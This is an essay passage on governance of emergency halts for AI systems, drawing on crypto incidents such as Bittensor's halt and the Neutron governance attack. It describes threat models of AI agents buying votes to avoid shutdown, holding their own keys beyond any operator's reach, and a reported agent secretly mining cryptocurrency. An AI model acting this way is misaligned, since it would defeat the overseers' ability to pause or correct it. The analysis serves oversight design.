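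MKR holders who had enough tokens ready could have triggered the ESM in minutes, but a small group that stays on call with its tokens ready is effectively a council. If an AI system can do serious harm in seconds, even a council would be too slow, and only automatic monitoring could pause it in time.

### Bittensor's halt in July 2024

Bittensor, a decentralised AI network with its own token, TAO, comes closest to a real example. At 7:06 pm UTC on 2 July 2024, a thief began emptying users' wallets with keys stolen through a malicious software package. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network, noticed unusual transfers at 7:26. By 7:41 it had stopped all transactions by putting the network's validators, the computers that process them, behind a firewall. The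 thief took about $8 million in TAO.

Token holders had a formal role in governing the network at the time. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes a Senate of the top delegates, which had to approve by majority any proposals from three foundation employees. But the foundation and the core developers carried out the halt, and the fifteen minutes between noticing the theft and stopping it left little time for a Senate vote. Users later got to vote on whether to destroy some of the TAO supply, according to CryptoSlate's *Bittensor proposes burning 10% supply to stabilize TAO following $8 million exploit*.

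In this episode, a payment system was halted because of a theft. It is good evidence about how quickly a halt can happen, but it is no evidence about how well token holders would judge whether an AI model is dangerous, because nobody had to decide that.

Bittensor has since moved further from token voting. It removed the Senate's voting function, and as of mid-2026 three foundation keys controlled upgrades and other privileged operations, according to Bittensor's *Governance*. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) would add up to 32 reviewers, drawn from large stakers and the owners of leading subnets. Once two of the three foundation members had approved a proposal, it would take effect after one to two days unless 51% of the reviewers voted to cancel it. If 75% voted in favour, it would take effect almost immediately. That might be fast enough for an emergency if enough reviewers were available,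 but Bittensor hadn't put the plan into use by the summer of 2026.

### Why owners might leave a dangerous system running

A fast shutdown doesn't help if the people who control it don't want to use it. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because stopping a system disrupts operations and puts its operator at a competitive disadvantage. Token holders would have the same problem if their tokens gave them a share of the system's profits.

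Suppose a halt would cost the owners $10 billion. Without it, there is a 10% chance of $1 trillion in harm, of which the owners would bear 5%, or $50 billion. By halting, they would avoid an expected loss of $5 billion at a cost of $10 billion, so they let the system run. Society as a whole would have avoided an expected loss of $100 billion. Owners who care only about money will halt if

**chance of disaster × owners' share × total harm > cost of halting**

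With a 5% share, they will wait until the chance of disaster is above 20%, even though nobody in this example is ignorant or reckless. If the $10 billion is the only cost of the halt, society would want one whenever the chance is above 1%. Spreading the tokens more widely doesn't help, because someone with a thousandth of the tokens faces a thousandth of both the cost and the saving, which leaves the threshold unchanged.

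Liability would change the decision if it raised the owners' share of the harm above 10%. But a court can't collect more than the owners have. If their share is $50 billion because that is all the company is worth, making the company liable for the full $1 trillion would not change the decision.

A bond avoids this problem by having the owners deposit a sum before launch, which they would lose if the disaster happened. Alternatively, a fund could pay them part of the cost of halting.

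| Arrangement | Expected loss from running | Cost of halting | What the owners do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | $5 billion | $10 billion | Keep running |
| Full liability, and they can pay | $100 billion | $10 billion | Halt |
| Full liability, but they have only $50 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | Keep running |
| A $60 billion bond on top of their $50 billion | $11 billion | $10 billion | Halt |
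| A fund that pays them $6 billion to halt | $5 billion | $4 billion | Halt |

The bond has to be worth more than the company, so insurers or outside investors would probably have to fund it. That could be useful, since they would then have their own reason to demand a halt.

The fund is much cheaper. At $9.5 billion, it would make the owners halt whenever the chance of disaster was above 1%, as society would want. At more than $10 billion, the owners could make money by halting a healthy system. A levy on AI companies could pay for the fund, though many people would object to rewarding the owner of a dangerous system for switching it off. Owners who expected the payment might also take less care to prevent the danger.

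By contrast, a charge for triggering a shutdown, like the ESM's, would make owners in this example even less willing to act.

### Buying the switch

An operator that expected to lose $10 billion from a halt could also try to buy control of the vote. Pahari and colleagues note that anyone can buy governance tokens anonymously, and *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) reports that turnout in these organisations is often well below 10% of members. Suppose all the tokens that control the halt are worth $5 billion and holders of a tenth of them usually vote. With slightly more than $500 million of tokens, the operator could outvote them and raise the threshold for a halt out of reach. Even if its purchases doubled the price, it would spend about $1 billion, a tenth of its expected loss from a halt, and would still own the tokens.

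Control can cost far less than that. In September 2026 an attacker spent $20,199 on the governance tokens of Neutron, a blockchain that had entered a maintenance phase earlier that year. *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026) reports that the attacker passed a proposal that gave them control of two applications and took $9.5 million, about 470 times what they had spent. Neutron's tokens had become cheap while its applications still held a lot of money. An ageing AI model could be in the same position if investors lost interest in its token but thousands of businesses still used it.

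Two halts, rather than a vote, limited the loss to about $1.8 million. A pause of Neutron trapped about $5 million, and then the validators who run Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, stopped that whole network for more than 24 hours. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the validators also moved the attacker's remaining tokens on Cosmos Hub to a wallet controlled jointly by several of the companies that run the network. The validators had overruled the result of a token purchase, but they also shut out everyone else on Cosmos Hub for a day, although the attacker hadn't exploited that network.

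The attacker called the proposal "AI Agent Takeover", though neither account attributes the attack to an AI. An AI agent could afford such a purchase. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, describe one agent, Terminal of Truths, that promoted a token in its wallet until the holding was worth over $1 million. They also report that researchers at Alibaba found an agent mining cryptocurrency through hidden network connections without being told to. Buying votes to avoid being switched off would go well beyond either case, but if an agent did it, other voters might not be able to tell.

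AI could also influence the vote by advising holders. Capponi and colleagues built an agent that reads a proposal and the discussion around it and chooses how to vote. On 3,383 past proposals from eight organisations, its choices agreed strongly with the actual outcomes. But the researchers told it to pick whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth. An agent with that instruction would be a poor judge of whether to halt the organisation's main product, for the same reason as the owners who expected to lose $5 billion. If many holders followed the same model's advice, their votes would amount to a single recommendation, possibly from the model they were voting on.

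One remedy is to ban the sale of tokens. DXdao, one of the organisations that Pahari and colleagues studied, uses tokens that holders can't transfer, and its largest voter has about 5% of the votes. A ban removes the open market, but bribery is still possible. Someone also has to decide who deserves tokens, which makes the arrangement look more like an electorate or a jury than the ESM.

### Agents that hold their own keys

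A token-weighted halt would work best for AI agents that run partly on a blockchain. Some developers now run agents on decentralised networks, inside sealed parts of a processor, where the agent can hold the keys to its own money. Marino and Juels warn that if such an agent also uses a pseudonym, there may be no way to identify it or switch it off. It has no single operator that an official could send an order to.

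A builder could give the agent a wallet that freezes once enough token holders ask for it. Like the ESM, the freeze would need nobody's cooperation. Marino and Juels recommend research into related controls, including kill switches in smart contracts, spending limits, and wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's. They don't propose token voting.

All of these have to be in place before the agent starts work, and a criminal who builds an agent to run scams will leave them out. Freezing a wallet would hurt an agent that has to pay for its own computing power, but the underlying model would keep running and the agent could still use any other wallets it has opened. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can still restrict agents without a built-in control, because agents use exchanges to turn tokens into ordinary money and issuers can freeze their funds. Marino and Juels accept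 that these intermediaries reduce the danger, but note that they differ in how strictly they check their customers.

### Five possible holders of the power

The table compares token holders with four alternatives. The entries are rough judgements, based partly on crypto incidents, because almost nobody has had to decide whether to halt a deployed AI model.

| | Speed | False halts | Missed halts | How someone could capture it | Legitimacy | Restart |
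|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds to minutes once it decides | Few, since halts cost it money | Many, for the same reason | Pressure from investors | Weak, since outsiders bear most of the harm | Quick, perhaps too quick |
| Government official | Hours or more, and the operator must comply | Likely if one person can decide alone | Likely if officials hear of the danger late | Lobbying or political pressure | Strong if the law sets limits and courts review orders | Slow if orders have no expiry date |
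| Token holders | Days, unless they prepare in advance | Few with a high threshold, but speculators may want one | Many | Buying or borrowing tokens | Weak unless tokens track exposure to harm | Needs another vote |
| Mixed panel, *k* of *n* | About an hour if members are on call | Few if members judge independently | Few if members judge independently | Has to win over several different groups | Fairly strong if affected people choose some members | The same panel can approve it |
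| Affected users | Days | Few, since users need the service | Many when the harm falls on others | Fake accounts | Strong for users, weak for everyone else | Users will press for it early |

Giving the vote to affected users would work less well for AI than it would have for MakerDAO. Dai holders stood to lose their own money if the system failed. People who use an AI model may benefit from it every day while the risk falls mostly on others, such as the owner of a computer that an escaped agent attacks. Users could then repeat the owners' mistake by weighing a small share of the harm against the whole benefit. Any electorate for an AI halt would need to include outsiders, though nobody has a list of them.

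A mixed panel looks best overall, provided that no two groups can control it by working together. Suppose it has nine members and a halt needs five votes. The company and the government appoint two members each, and customers elect two. The other three are an outside engineer, a security specialist and a representative of the wider public. If the company and the government collude, their four members can neither order a halt nor prevent one that the other five want. The panel would therefore guard against the friendly official and the greedy executives more reliably than a token that either could buy.

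There is still little evidence for panels. In Elem and Talmon's data, councils had a higher success rate than holders of a few keys, but there were only nine council cases, which may have been easier. All nine members of an AI panel might also rely on the same monitoring data from one company, so the panel would need its own access to the system's records.

### Letting a few people pause and many people decide

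A pause needs less agreement than a permanent shutdown, so different groups could hold the two powers. Take the earlier model of ten independent holders, with one real emergency in every hundred scares, and suppose missing an emergency would cost $10 billion. If a false pause costs $50 million, the best rule is to require four of the ten to agree. If a false shutdown costs $10 billion, the best rule is to require six.

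Software could suspend a single agent or account within seconds. Any two on-call panel members could pause a larger part of the system for up to three days, and five of the nine members could extend the pause. Before a permanent shutdown, a much larger group would hear from customers and check that a backup worked. Starting with the narrowest measure seems sensible because Elem and Talmon found that narrow interventions contained incidents at least as well as broad ones and were slightly faster.

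Temporary powers tend to become permanent. Elem and Talmon mention Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948. The people who impose a pause on an AI system therefore shouldn't be able to renew it on their own. But letting the power to pause expire can remove protection too early. Balancer, a crypto exchange, had built some of its trading pools so that nobody could pause them after a fixed period. During an attack in November 2025, its team could pause the newer pools but not the older ones. A pause on an AI system could safely lapse after three days unless a larger group renewed it, provided the power to impose a new one lasted as long as anyone ran the model.

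It is less clear how the larger group should review the smaller group's actions. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a plan for the Cardano blockchain's voting system, points out that crises unfold in minutes or hours, much faster than Cardano's votes. It lists as an open question how voters should ratify, review or reverse emergency actions afterwards. At a minimum, the people who paused an AI system would have to publish their reasons and hand over the records, or the reviewers would have only the company's account of events to judge.

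The decision to shut a model down permanently can be slow because a hosted model does no further harm while it is switched off, apart from the loss of its services. The operator can store the weights while people debate, and token holders could join the debate without delaying an emergency response. The exception is when thieves are about to copy the model. Deleting the weights immediately might be the only way to keep them from spreading, so the people on call would need clear rules for when they could do that without waiting for everyone else.
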